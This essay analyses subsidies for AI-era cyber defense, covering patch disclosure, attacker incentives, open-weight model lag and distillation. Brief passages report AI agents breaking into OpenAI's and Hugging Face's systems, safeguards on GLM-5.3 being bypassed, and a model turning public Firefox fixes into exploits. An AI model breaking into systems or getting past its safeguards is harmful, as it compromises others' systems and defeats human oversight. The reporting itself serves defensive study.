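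curl provides a more direct test because its maintainers have published a verdict on every finding. In May, they accepted one of five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had called "confirmed". On November 5, OSS Scanner sent them 45 more. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all. The last was completely backward, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

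On these results, 91 percent of the reports described a real problem but only 11 percent described a vulnerability. Anthropic's report of a high rate of valid findings and the maintainers' frustration can therefore both be justified. The 11 percent figure is low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. curl has also had far more security checks than most software, so a less examined project would probably get more serious findings.

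Even accurate reports take a lot of work to handle. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that reports now run to hundreds of lines and that AI tools still struggle to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Of the 41 real problems that OSS Scanner found, 11 were still open on November 18. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

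### When a patch reveals the flaw

The changed lines in a patch to an open-source program can show attackers where the flaw was. If the new version checks the length of an incoming message and the old one did not, an attacker knows what to try on machines that still run the old version. AI models can also look for related mistakes that the patch missed.

Suppose a secret flaw has a probability *p* of leading to an attack on a given machine. Publishing a patch raises that probability to *q* for machines without the patch, and a share *i* of machines install it in time. The average risk then changes from *p* to *q* × (1 − *i*). Publishing the patch therefore reduces the average risk only if *q* is less than twice *p* when half the machines install it in time, or less than ten times *p* when 90 percent do.

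Maintainers still have reason to fix flaws, because a secret flaw becomes more dangerous as attackers get better models, and a patch protects everyone who eventually installs it. But by this calculation, a funder who pays for more patches without improving installation may get much less protection than they would expect from the number of patches.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) concludes that flaws no longer stay secret for long, because different searchers are increasingly finding the same ones. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will shorten the usual 90-day wait before publication to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. After a patch comes out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing the full technical details. That delay gives users some time to install the patch, but it does not hide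 the patch itself.

A shorter disclosure deadline helps if it gets maintainers to fix a flaw sooner. If they already have more work than they can handle, it may only expose the flaw to attackers before a patch exists. Anthropic says it will agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings, supply patches where possible, and allow more time for flaws that are hard to fix. The new deadlines do not cover unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner.

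The PHP emergency in October 2026 shows how hard it is to choose a disclosure deadline. The official fix came out 71 days after the security team learned that attackers could use the flaw to take over servers. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaw public almost six weeks before the fix was ready. But waiting was also risky, since the first attempted attacks came before the fix was released.

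Companies that distribute PHP need an emergency patch in advance so that their customers can install it immediately, but any of them may release it too early, as one did in October. A quick patch can also be incomplete, as one of PHP's October repairs was, and show attackers where to look for the remaining flaw.

### Waiting for users to install the fix

Many of the servers exposed in the PHP emergency ran versions that PHP's developers no longer patched. Their owners had to upgrade, which can break older programs, or find someone else to adapt the fix to the old version. Paying PHP's developers to write the patch faster would have done little to protect these servers.

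Delays are common even when a patch is available. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to have exploited and 107 days to patch other flaws. The small difference suggests that many organizations give exploited flaws little priority over the rest. The data come from February 2026 and cover flaws published over the previous two years, so they may not reflect current practice.

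*Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,293 firms, between 86 and 97 percent of unrepaired critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old. The share is high partly because it counts only open flaws. If a firm fixes nine out of ten flaws within a day and leaves the tenth for years, nearly all its open flaws at any moment will be old. The survey therefore shows that firms leave some flaws unrepaired for a long time, but not that they are slow to fix most of them.

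Attackers can profit from old flaws. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and for 47 percent of the flaws it was more than a year. These times are longer partly because CISA started the list only in 2021 and added older flaws to it. Attackers may also have used some flaws long before anyone confirmed it.

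Other attacks come too quickly for any normal update schedule. In Heaton's data, attackers exploited 13 percent of the flaws on or before the day they were published. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's corresponding figure of 29 percent for flaws first known to be exploited in 2025. Installing patches faster cannot stop an attack that comes before the patch, but it can limit how many machines stay vulnerable afterward.

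AI may lengthen these delays by increasing the number of updates. Microsoft set a record for security fixes in three consecutive monthly releases in 2026. An administrator who treats every fix as equally urgent could spend days on flaws that attackers will never use. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that attacks concentrate on a small share of flaws, and recommended ranking flaws by how likely they are to be exploited, how exposed the affected system is and how far the damage could spread.

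### Where another dollar does most

A subsidy for installing patches can be worth more than one that pays for additional patches. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack on a given machine while it is secret. Without patches, the expected number of attacks per machine is one. If publishing a patch raises the chance to 1.5 percent for machines without it, and half the machines install each patch in time, patching all 100 flaws lowers the average to 0.75.

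Raising the share that install in time from 50 to 60 percent lowers the number again, to 0.60. At the old installation rate, the same reduction would take another 60 patches, which would cost about $217,000 at the $3,618 per fix in the Firefox example. A funder who can raise installation by ten percentage points for less than that should do so first.

These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has published a good estimate of what it costs to raise installation rates. Still, the delays are long enough that an extra dollar probably helps most when spent on installation, provided that many users benefit. Automatic updates and tested versions of a patch for older systems do benefit many users. Helping one company install its updates may mainly protect that company, and can divert attackers to others.

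For unpatched flaws, subsidies should go to people who check reports and prepare fixes, and to the maintainers who review those fixes. Outside engineers are easier to hire for checking and fixing than for review, which requires knowing the project well. Anthropic's $35 million credit fund for open-source security lists patching flaws in widely used projects as one of its priorities, but credits can pay only for the model's share of that work. Searching for more flaws is still worthwhile in projects that nobody has examined with current AI tools, but elsewhere it mostly adds to a queue that is growing by 18 reports a day.

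## How attackers respond when defense is subsidized

When a subsidy pays for better protection, attackers can give up, keep trying or look for another way in. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) restates a common argument that the incentive to attack shrinks when technology helps defense more than offense. But attackers who expect a smaller profit may still attack, so a subsidy can protect its recipients without reducing the number of attacks.

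### When an attack pays

Suppose a successful attack earns the attacker *G*, each attempt costs *C*, and defense stops a share *p* of attempts. The attacker's expected profit is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *C*.

Attacks stop being profitable on average once *p*, the share of attempts that defense stops, is above 1 − *C*/*G*, where *C* is the cost of an attempt and *G* is the gain from a successful one. If a break-in is worth $100,000 and an attempt costs $50,000, defense has to stop more than half of attempts. If an attempt costs $10,000, it has to stop more than 90 percent.

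The cost of an attempt includes labor and the risk of punishment. Murphy and Stone argue that attacks used to need skilled people at many stages, and that there were far fewer such people than vulnerable companies. Well-paid software jobs drew some of them away from crime, and the threat of prison deterred others. Investigators often identified attackers by human habits, such as reusing the same malicious code. AI reduces the labor and may remove some of these clues. A defense that stops 60 percent of attempts would deter the attacker in the example if an attempt costs $50,000, but not if AI cuts the cost to $10,000.

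### Adoption without deterrence

*Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models these decisions as an evolutionary game, in which players copy others who earn more instead of calculating their own best choice. Attackers choose whether to attack, and defenders choose whether to buy protection. Defenders pay *K* for protection, lose *L* in a breach, and gain *B* from avoiding one.

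| Situation | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a protected defender | *pB* − *K* − (1 − *p*)*L* | (1 − *p*)*G* − *C* |
| Attack on an unprotected defender | −*L* | *G* − *C* |
| Protection but no attack | *B* − *K* | 0 |
| No protection and no attack | 0 | 0 |

A defender under attack gains from protection if it costs less than *p* × (*B* + *L*), where *p* is the probability that protection works. In one of the paper's examples, *p* is 9 percent, *B* is 0.37 and *L* is 0.43, in the model's own units. Protection is worth 0.072 to the defender but costs 0.34, so nobody buys it. A subsidy of about 0.27, or 79 percent of the price, would make it worth adopting.

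In this example, attackers would keep attacking even if the subsidy led defenders to adopt protection. A successful attack earns them 0.52 and an attempt costs 0.29, so they expect a profit of 0.23 from an unprotected defender and 0.18 from a protected one. Protection would have to work more than 44 percent of the time to deter them. The subsidy is also poor value, because the protection it encourages costs 0.34 and benefits defenders by only 0.072. It would pay for itself only if each breach also cost other people about 3, seven times what it costs the defender.

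In another of the paper's examples, defenders would buy protection without a subsidy. It works 26 percent of the time and is worth 0.46 to a defender, more than twice its price of 0.20. But a successful attack earns 0.90 and an attempt costs 0.41, so attacking a protected defender still yields an expected profit of about 0.26. Attacking becomes unprofitable only when protection works more than about 54 percent of the time. A discount on the existing product would save defenders money without deterring attacks, so a funder who wanted to deter them would have to pay for a better product. If AI halved the cost of an attempt, that product would have to work more than 77 percent of the time.

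Adoption and deterrence are separate effects of a subsidy. Defenders adopt protection when it costs them less than it saves, but whether it deters attackers depends on how well it works and on what attackers earn and spend. Protection can therefore be worth buying for the attacks it stops, even if it deters nobody.

The model probably makes deterrence look too durable. When nobody attacks, a protected defender receives *B*, the benefit of avoiding a breach, but an unprotected defender receives nothing, even though it has avoided a breach too. Bashir and colleagues also assume that *B* is larger than the cost of protection. Defenders in the model therefore keep paying for protection after attacks stop. Real defenders might let it lapse, and attackers could then return.

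### Committed defenders

Bashir and colleagues then let defenders choose between strong and weak protection. In their main example, strong protection costs 0.41 and stops 82 percent of attacks, while weak protection costs 0.20 and stops 75 percent. A few of the 100 defenders are committed, which means that they always use strong protection. They represent organizations such as government agencies and regulated companies. The others compare earnings and sometimes switch. The chance that one player copies another is

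1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is how much more the other player earns and β sets how strongly players respond to it. When β is zero, copying is a coin toss.

Committed defenders give the others someone to copy, but strong protection remains expensive, so many defenders go back to the weak kind. The subsidy pays the committed defenders' full cost of 0.41. Bashir and colleagues tested it in 10,000 games with randomly chosen payoffs, focusing on games in which strong protection makes attacks less attractive. The long-run averages were:

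| Defenders | Using strong protection | Attack attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None committed | 58% | 39.3% | 13.4% |
| 6 committed | 81% | 37.5% | 10.8% |
| 6 committed and subsidized | 99.8% | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| All 100 committed, no subsidy | 100% | 36.2% | 9.1% |

Subsidized commitment clearly works better than commitment alone. Compared with no commitment, it reduces successful attacks by about a third but attempts by only 8 percent, so most of the improvement comes from stopping attempted attacks.

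The main example also needs only about six subsidized defenders, because a defender under attack earns only slightly less with strong protection than with weak protection (0.165 versus 0.188, a difference of 0.022). Bashir and colleagues add the subsidy to the average earnings that other defenders see when they decide whom to copy. Six payments of 0.41 raise that average by 0.025, just enough to make strong protection look better, but five are too few. If strong protection cost 0.10 more, the funder would have to subsidize 24 defenders.

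Defenders who copy the committed ones don't receive the subsidy, so they pay the full 0.41 and end up slightly worse off than before. The policy works because the copiers see what the committed defenders earn but don't notice that part of it comes from a funder. That may not hold in practice, since a hospital choosing a security system would probably ask how its neighbor had paid for one.

The funder could avoid relying on this mistake for slightly less money. Subsidizing six defenders costs 2.46. Paying all 100 defenders 0.023 each to use strong protection would cost 2.30 and make the switch worthwhile for every defender. The main example from Bashir and colleagues doesn't support their suggestion that targeted support may outperform uniform support.

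### What the welfare gain leaves out

With ten committed defenders, the subsidy raises defenders' average payoff from 0.274 to 0.315. Bashir and colleagues present this as a welfare gain but do not subtract the cost of the subsidy. Ten payments of 0.41, spread over 100 defenders, come to 0.041 each, which equals the entire gain. If defenders paid for the subsidy through taxes, they would be no better off than with commitment alone. Commitment adds only 0.010 to their average payoff. The subsidy could still be worthwhile if breaches also hurt outsiders, who are not included in the model.

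The deterrence in this example comes mostly from an assumption about attackers' costs. An attempt costs 0.10 against weak protection and 0.85 against strong protection, although strong protection stops only seven percentage points more attacks. Attackers therefore lose an average of 0.51 when they attack a strongly protected defender. If AI reduced their cost from 0.85 to less than 0.34, these attacks would become profitable, even if the protection still stopped the same share of them.

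Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers are all alike and do not adapt. These attackers can stop attacking, but they can't develop a new method. The paper also concludes that subsidizing defenders works better than penalizing attackers, but it doesn't compare the costs of the two policies. In its tests of the simpler game, attacks collapse once an attempt costs attackers more than about 0.55, so penalties could also work if a government could make them large enough.

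### Switching to another method

An attacker who can no longer use a software flaw may steal a password or deceive an employee. Suppose a break-in is worth $1 million. Using a software flaw costs $20,000 and works 10 percent of the time, for an expected profit of $80,000. Deceiving an employee costs $30,000 and works 8 percent of the time, for an expected profit of $50,000. A subsidy that halves the success rate of the software attack reduces its expected profit to $30,000, so the attacker switches to deception. The chance of a break-in falls from 10 percent to 8 percent, rather than to the 5 percent the funder may have expected.

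Switching can even make the victim worse off. If deception costs $100,000 but works 15 percent of the time, it also earns the attacker $50,000. The attacker had avoided it because of the cost, but the subsidy makes it the best option. The attacker earns less than before, but the chance of a break-in rises to 15 percent. Some attackers may quit because profits are lower, which would offset part of the harm.

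Attackers can also get in by deceiving people, as in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes Binance's account of the attack, which includes a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and the misuse of an internal AI tool. Paying people to search open-source code for flaws would have done little about the interview, although better checks on developer tools might have helped. The case doesn't show that stronger software drove the hackers to deception, since they may have preferred it anyway.

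The Binance case shows how hard it is to deter attacks on very valuable targets. If the hackers had spent $10 million on preparation and expected to steal $6.3 billion, Binance's defenses would have had to work more than 99.8 percent of the time to make the attempt unprofitable. Limiting what a thief can take may be easier. If the most anyone could steal was $50 million, defenses that worked a little more than 80 percent of the time would be enough to make the same $10 million attack unprofitable.

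Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that Binance rebuilt its systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* reports that the company is also spending more on AI-enabled detection and planning a security research fund. Detection would reduce the reward for an attack if it stopped transfers early enough, but research on software flaws would help less against another fake interview.

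### Switching to another victim

Attackers can also keep their method and switch to victims whose defenses aren't subsidized, as car thieves did when Ford advertised which models had trackers. How much this reduces the benefit of a subsidy depends on how many attacks the attackers have time for.

Suppose an attack on either of two clinics costs $10,000 and has a 20 percent chance of bringing in $200,000. A subsidy cuts the chance of success at one clinic to 10 percent. An attacker with time for only one attack will choose the other clinic, where the chance is still 20 percent, so the subsidy moves the risk without reducing it.

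An attacker who uses AI may have time to attack both clinics. Without the subsidy, this attacker would break into 0.4 clinics on average. With it, the average is 0.3, because attacking the subsidized clinic is still profitable but succeeds less often. AI therefore increases the number of attacks, but it may also reduce the diversion of attacks to other targets. If attackers can already attack every profitable target, protecting one doesn't free up time to attack another.

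### When both sides invest more

Subsidized defenders and their attackers may both increase their efforts, especially if the same AI tools reach both. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, rising effort by both sides favored attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this race in units of effort, each of which finds one flaw on average. Suppose a program has 10 flaws. If attackers spend *A* units and defenders spend *D*, and neither spends more than 10, attackers end up with

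*A* × (10 − *D*)/10

zero-days.

The formula gives the size of the attackers' response that would cancel one extra unit of subsidized defensive effort:

| Effort by each side before the subsidy | Attackers' zero-days | Extra attacker effort that cancels the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.6 | No amount is enough |

When attackers and defenders have barely started searching for flaws, attackers can offset the subsidy's benefit with an eighth of the effort it paid for. Once both sides have found half of the flaws, attackers have to add more effort than the subsidy paid for. A subsidy is therefore safer for software that defenders can search thoroughly than for software where it pays for only a brief search.

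Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to make rising investment favor attackers first and defenders later. Fully fixing a flaw must make it nearly useless to attackers, and defenders must be able to fix every flaw if they invest enough. At lower levels of investment, attackers must be likely to find gaps. The overall attack must have a real chance of success if one of these gaps gives the attacker a way in, and almost none if every route is closed.

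Real software often doesn't meet the conditions that favor defenders, because many users install patches late and programmers keep introducing new flaws. But Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may lead attackers and defenders to find the same flaws, which would help defenders.

Some kinds of attack may never reach the later stage that favors defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a ship. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship probably can't surround itself with enough of them to block every path. If both sides double the number of missiles they fire, the expected number of hits doubles too.

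They left phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or gain access, for future work, but it may resemble the missile case. A program has a finite number of flaws, but attackers can always write another deceptive message. If filters stop 99 percent of messages, ten get through when attackers send 1,000 and 100 when they send 10,000. A subsidy that pushes attackers from software flaws to deception could therefore move them into a contest that defenders can't win by spending more. Login methods that don't rely on passwords people can give away may be a better investment than more filtering, because they block a whole type of attack.

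Other models give different accounts of how attackers respond. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), attackers first spend more as defensive spending rises, then cut back, and finally quit when it reaches what the paper calls the "Price of Deterrence". A modest subsidy could therefore increase attackers' effort, while a larger one could drive them away. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds that larger investments can erode an early defensive advantage, because defenders' spending on AI can raise the return on attackers' spending relative to the return on defenders' own. A funder can't know in advance which pattern a particular group of attackers will follow, so it makes sense to watch what they do and adjust the subsidy.

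### Who can afford to search

Attackers may search for flaws more than defenders do, even with the same tools, because they earn more from what they find. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) estimated this difference in earnings for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. A flaw in a smart contract can let an attacker take the money directly.

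In one model, scanning a contract with AI costs $3, and one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw. An attacker and a defender are equally likely to find it first. The attacker takes the full value of the exploit, *V*, while the defender receives a bounty of 10 percent of *V*. The expected profit from each scan is *V*/2,000 − $3 for the attacker and *V*/20,000 − $3 for the defender. Attackers therefore break even on exploits worth $6,000, and defenders on exploits worth $60,000.

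The difference grows as each side reinvests its earnings. An attacker who earns $100,000 from an exploit can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a defender who earns the $10,000 bounty can pay for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou warn that attackers could come to dominate unless bounties approach the full value of an exploit or defenders' costs fall by a factor of ten.

Larger bounties would close the gap in break-even values. A bounty of 50 percent lowers the defender's break-even value to $12,000, and only a bounty of 100 percent lowers it to $6,000. Most bounties would not have to be that large, however, because bounty hunters care about the payment in dollars. With these costs and odds, a payment of $6,000 justifies searching a contract of any value. A minimum bounty of $6,000 would therefore make it worthwhile to search every contract that attackers find worth searching. That minimum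 is the full value of the smallest exploits but only 6 percent of a $100,000 exploit.

Even if attackers and defenders broke even at the same exploit value, attackers would still get half of the flaws in this model. They would also profit much more from valuable contracts. With a $100,000 exploit and a 10 percent bounty, each scan earns an attacker $47 and a bounty hunter $2. More attackers would probably join the search, and defenders would then win fewer than half of the races. Gervais and Zhou fix the odds at one half, whereas in the bounty race model each side's chance depends on its effort.

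A 90 percent discount on scanning would also bring the defender's break-even value down to $6,000, with no change in bounties. But if attackers got the same discount, their break-even value would fall to $600 and the tenfold gap would remain. A bounty avoids this problem because it pays only people who report a flaw.

The "defender" in these calculations is a bounty hunter. A contract's owner has more reason to search for flaws, because a flaw puts the contract's full value at risk. An owner who scans a contract before publishing it also avoids racing thieves to find the flaw, so the $3 scan is worthwhile if the contract will hold more than $3,000. For new contracts, getting owners to scan before publishing would be cheaper than paying outsiders to compete with thieves.

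The dollar amounts exclude the cost of hardware and of having people check reports, and they are out of date because Gervais and Zhou ran their tests in mid-2025. If scanning becomes cheaper for everyone, both break-even values fall, but the ratio between them stays at ten to one as long as the bounty is 10 percent.

Removing flaws, by contrast, makes searching less profitable for both attackers and bounty hunters. If one contract in 10,000 had an exploitable flaw, instead of one in 1,000, both groups would have to scan ten times as many contracts to find each flaw. Attackers would need an exploit worth $60,000 to break even, so contracts holding less would no longer be worth searching. The minimum bounty would also rise from $6,000 to $60,000, and a funder that still offered $6,000 would lose its bounty hunters.

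## How long a subsidized advantage lasts

Removing flaws makes attacks harder only until new flaws replace them or attackers get better tools. How long a subsidized advantage lasts therefore depends on when the subsidy ends, when attackers get a model as good as the defenders', and when the security improvement wears off.

Funders choose when their subsidies end. OpenAI wants recipients to use its $1 billion by early March 2027, and its half-price offer to American state and local governments runs through 2028. Neither date depends on attackers' progress, so a subsidy can end while defenders still have the better model, or continue long after attackers have caught up.

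### How far attackers' models lag

Few attackers can train a leading AI model, so most use models they can rent or download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), nobody can withdraw them, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones therefore roughly measures how long restricted access can keep a capability from attackers.

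*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks and let them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also implies a lag of about four months.

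The research organization Epoch AI combines about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. On this index, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the lag had broadly held since July.

| Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag | Estimate by |
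|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI, CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), on long attacks | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), on three simulated networks | 5 months | AISI |

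A lag of this size makes a large practical difference. A Lyptus Research study, described by The Decoder, measured a model's ability by how long its tasks would take a human expert. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, the same time it took for task length to double. An attacker with an open model could therefore handle tasks about half as long as those a defender could handle with the best closed one. But the attacker pays less, since a full-length attempt in AISI's simulated networks cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude Opus model.

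The estimates leave some doubt about when attackers caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders in April. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published in late September, declared that comparable models had arrived. It reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Z.ai had announced the model on August 14 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On this account, Anthropic's partners had a lead of just under five months.

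Other tests suggest a longer lead. Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 at the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out seven months after Mythos Preview, matched the newer Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. A lead of five to seven months fits all of this evidence.

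A large gap in test scores can close quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American evaluation in July, while leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. Its developer, Moonshot AI, released K3.1 Pro three months later. *How far behind are open models?* adds that the first model to pass a test may have been lucky. If testers try more closed models than open ones, this luck makes the lag look longer than it is. Analysts can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up, so nobody yet knows how long the best closed models of late 2026 will stay ahead.

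Governments may have stronger models than the public can download. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that most assessments expect China to match the leading American models in slightly less than a year, if it hasn't already. That range is too wide to plan a program around, but defenders who are several months ahead of criminals may have no lead over a state.

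Some researchers doubt that restricted models gave defenders much of a lead even over criminals. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can find many of the same bugs without Mythos. The security firm Aisle says its own tools beat Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells these tools, but they did find real flaws in its audit of curl.

Epoch AI suggests that finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills, which would resolve part of the disagreement. The benchmarks in its index mostly measure exploit building, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on them. Attackers may already have had tools for finding many of the same flaws but lacked a model that could turn the harder ones into working attacks. If so, restricting access gave defenders time mainly by keeping attackers from using the model to build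 exploits, and defenders could have done much of their searching with cheaper public models.

### Copying a stronger model

A developer can shorten the lag by training its model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. To teach a model a hard skill, developers often let it try many times and train it on the successful attempts. If it succeeds once in 100 tries and each try costs $1, a useful example costs about $100. If a stronger model succeeds half the time and each try costs $5, an example takes two tries on average and costs about $10. The developer also gets solutions to train on that its own model might never have found.

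Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion remains unproven.

A White House memorandum from April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) countered that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber ability of GLM-5.1. A copier can add its own training, so its model may overtake the original at one skill but remain worse at others. GLM-5.3 is also uneven, whether or not Z.ai distilled it. It reportedly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of work with real vulnerabilities, but it trailed Western models on other security and coding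 tests (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

Distillation creates a conflict between helping more defenders and staying ahead of attackers. A rival can copy only a model it can query, so each additional organization with access adds another way for outputs to leak, such as through a stolen account. But keeping the group small doesn't guarantee a lasting lead, since GLM-5.3 arrived within five months of Mythos Preview, which few people outside Project Glasswing could use.

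### The defender's window

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman argues that AI will soon let attackers find flaws that have been in software for years. OpenAI gave trusted defenders its cyber capabilities first, but open-weight models are only a few months behind, so Brockman thinks defenders should find and fix their old flaws before those models catch up. After that, he expects the economics to favor defense, because models could write much safer code and prove mathematically that a program meets its security requirements. More than 150 organizations joined OpenAI in a similar appeal, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

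A public OpenAI model found 13 issues on Brockman's own website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. This is good evidence that a model can fix issues as well as find them, at least on a simple site where a change can't break other people's systems.

Many repairs would take longer than a five-month window. If a maintainer takes Anthropic's usual 90 days to fix a flaw, and organizations then take 87 days to install the patch, the median for exploited flaws, the repair takes 177 days, or almost six months. Half of the organizations would take longer. Even if the maintainer finishes in two weeks, the total is about 100 days, so a flaw found halfway through the window would still be open on many machines when the window ends.

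Attackers also don't need a model equal to the defenders' if they can find vulnerabilities by reading the defenders' fixes. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive the update. Working from these fixes, GLM-5.3 built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 of computing each. It had up to 48 hours per attack, and the fastest took 12.

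Preparation and earlier experiments brought the cost of the Firefox work to more than $100,000, though an attacker could spread that over many targets. Similar attempts against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. The Firefox result still weakens Brockman's argument, because a better model for defenders produces more fixes, and attackers with older models can use each fix as a hint. The window helps only if users receive updates faster than attackers can read them. Mozilla and Google have moved to weekly browser updates, which may not be fast enough.

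Z.ai objects to the restrictions themselves. Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and smaller security teams, not only to a few companies with closed models. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. A small team that no access program has approved may first gain an advantage when an open-weight model is released. But the same release gives attackers the model too, and a small team may be slow to use it.

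OpenAI also has a commercial interest in urgency, since it sells some of the tools Brockman recommends. Its judgment of its models' abilities has been unreliable. Brockman admits that OpenAI underestimated them before AI agents broke into the research systems of OpenAI and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* adds that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing this risk.

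If the lag stays at four to seven months, defenders get a new head start with each new closed model, so the image of a closing window is also somewhat misleading. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day it announced its credits, and if past lags hold, an open model should match it between January and April 2027. The credits are due to run out in early March. By then OpenAI may have a better model that could find flaws Astra missed, but the recipients would have to pay for another search. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* therefore recommends an automated operation that finds and fixes flaws continuously. The advice is sensible, but a subsidy meant to last six months is poorly suited to continuous work.

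### Whether vulnerabilities run out

A one-time search has a lasting effect only if it substantially depletes a program's flaws. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that searches do this. If they did, people should report fewer flaws as a program ages. Rescorla examined several widely used programs and could not rule out that the rate of discovery stayed constant for years. If that many flaws remain, fixing one barely reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, while announcing it endangers everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

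Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging evidence in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Their *Milk or Wine* (2006) covers fifteen versions over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that period, 62 percent were already in the code at the start. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time, which suggests that the supply was shrinking, though slowly. The old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, which is equivalent to removing at most about 2.2 percent of them a month.

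Both studies relied on counts of reported flaws, which depend on how hard people search and what tools they use. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Part of the difference may come from a more thorough search, but a program that seems to be running out of flaws may only be running out of those that current tools can find. According to SC Media, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some about 40 years old.

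Such old flaws support Rescorla's doubt about searching by hand, but they are also a good reason to pay for repairs. A flaw that people overlooked for 40 years might have remained for many more, so removing it could have a lasting benefit.

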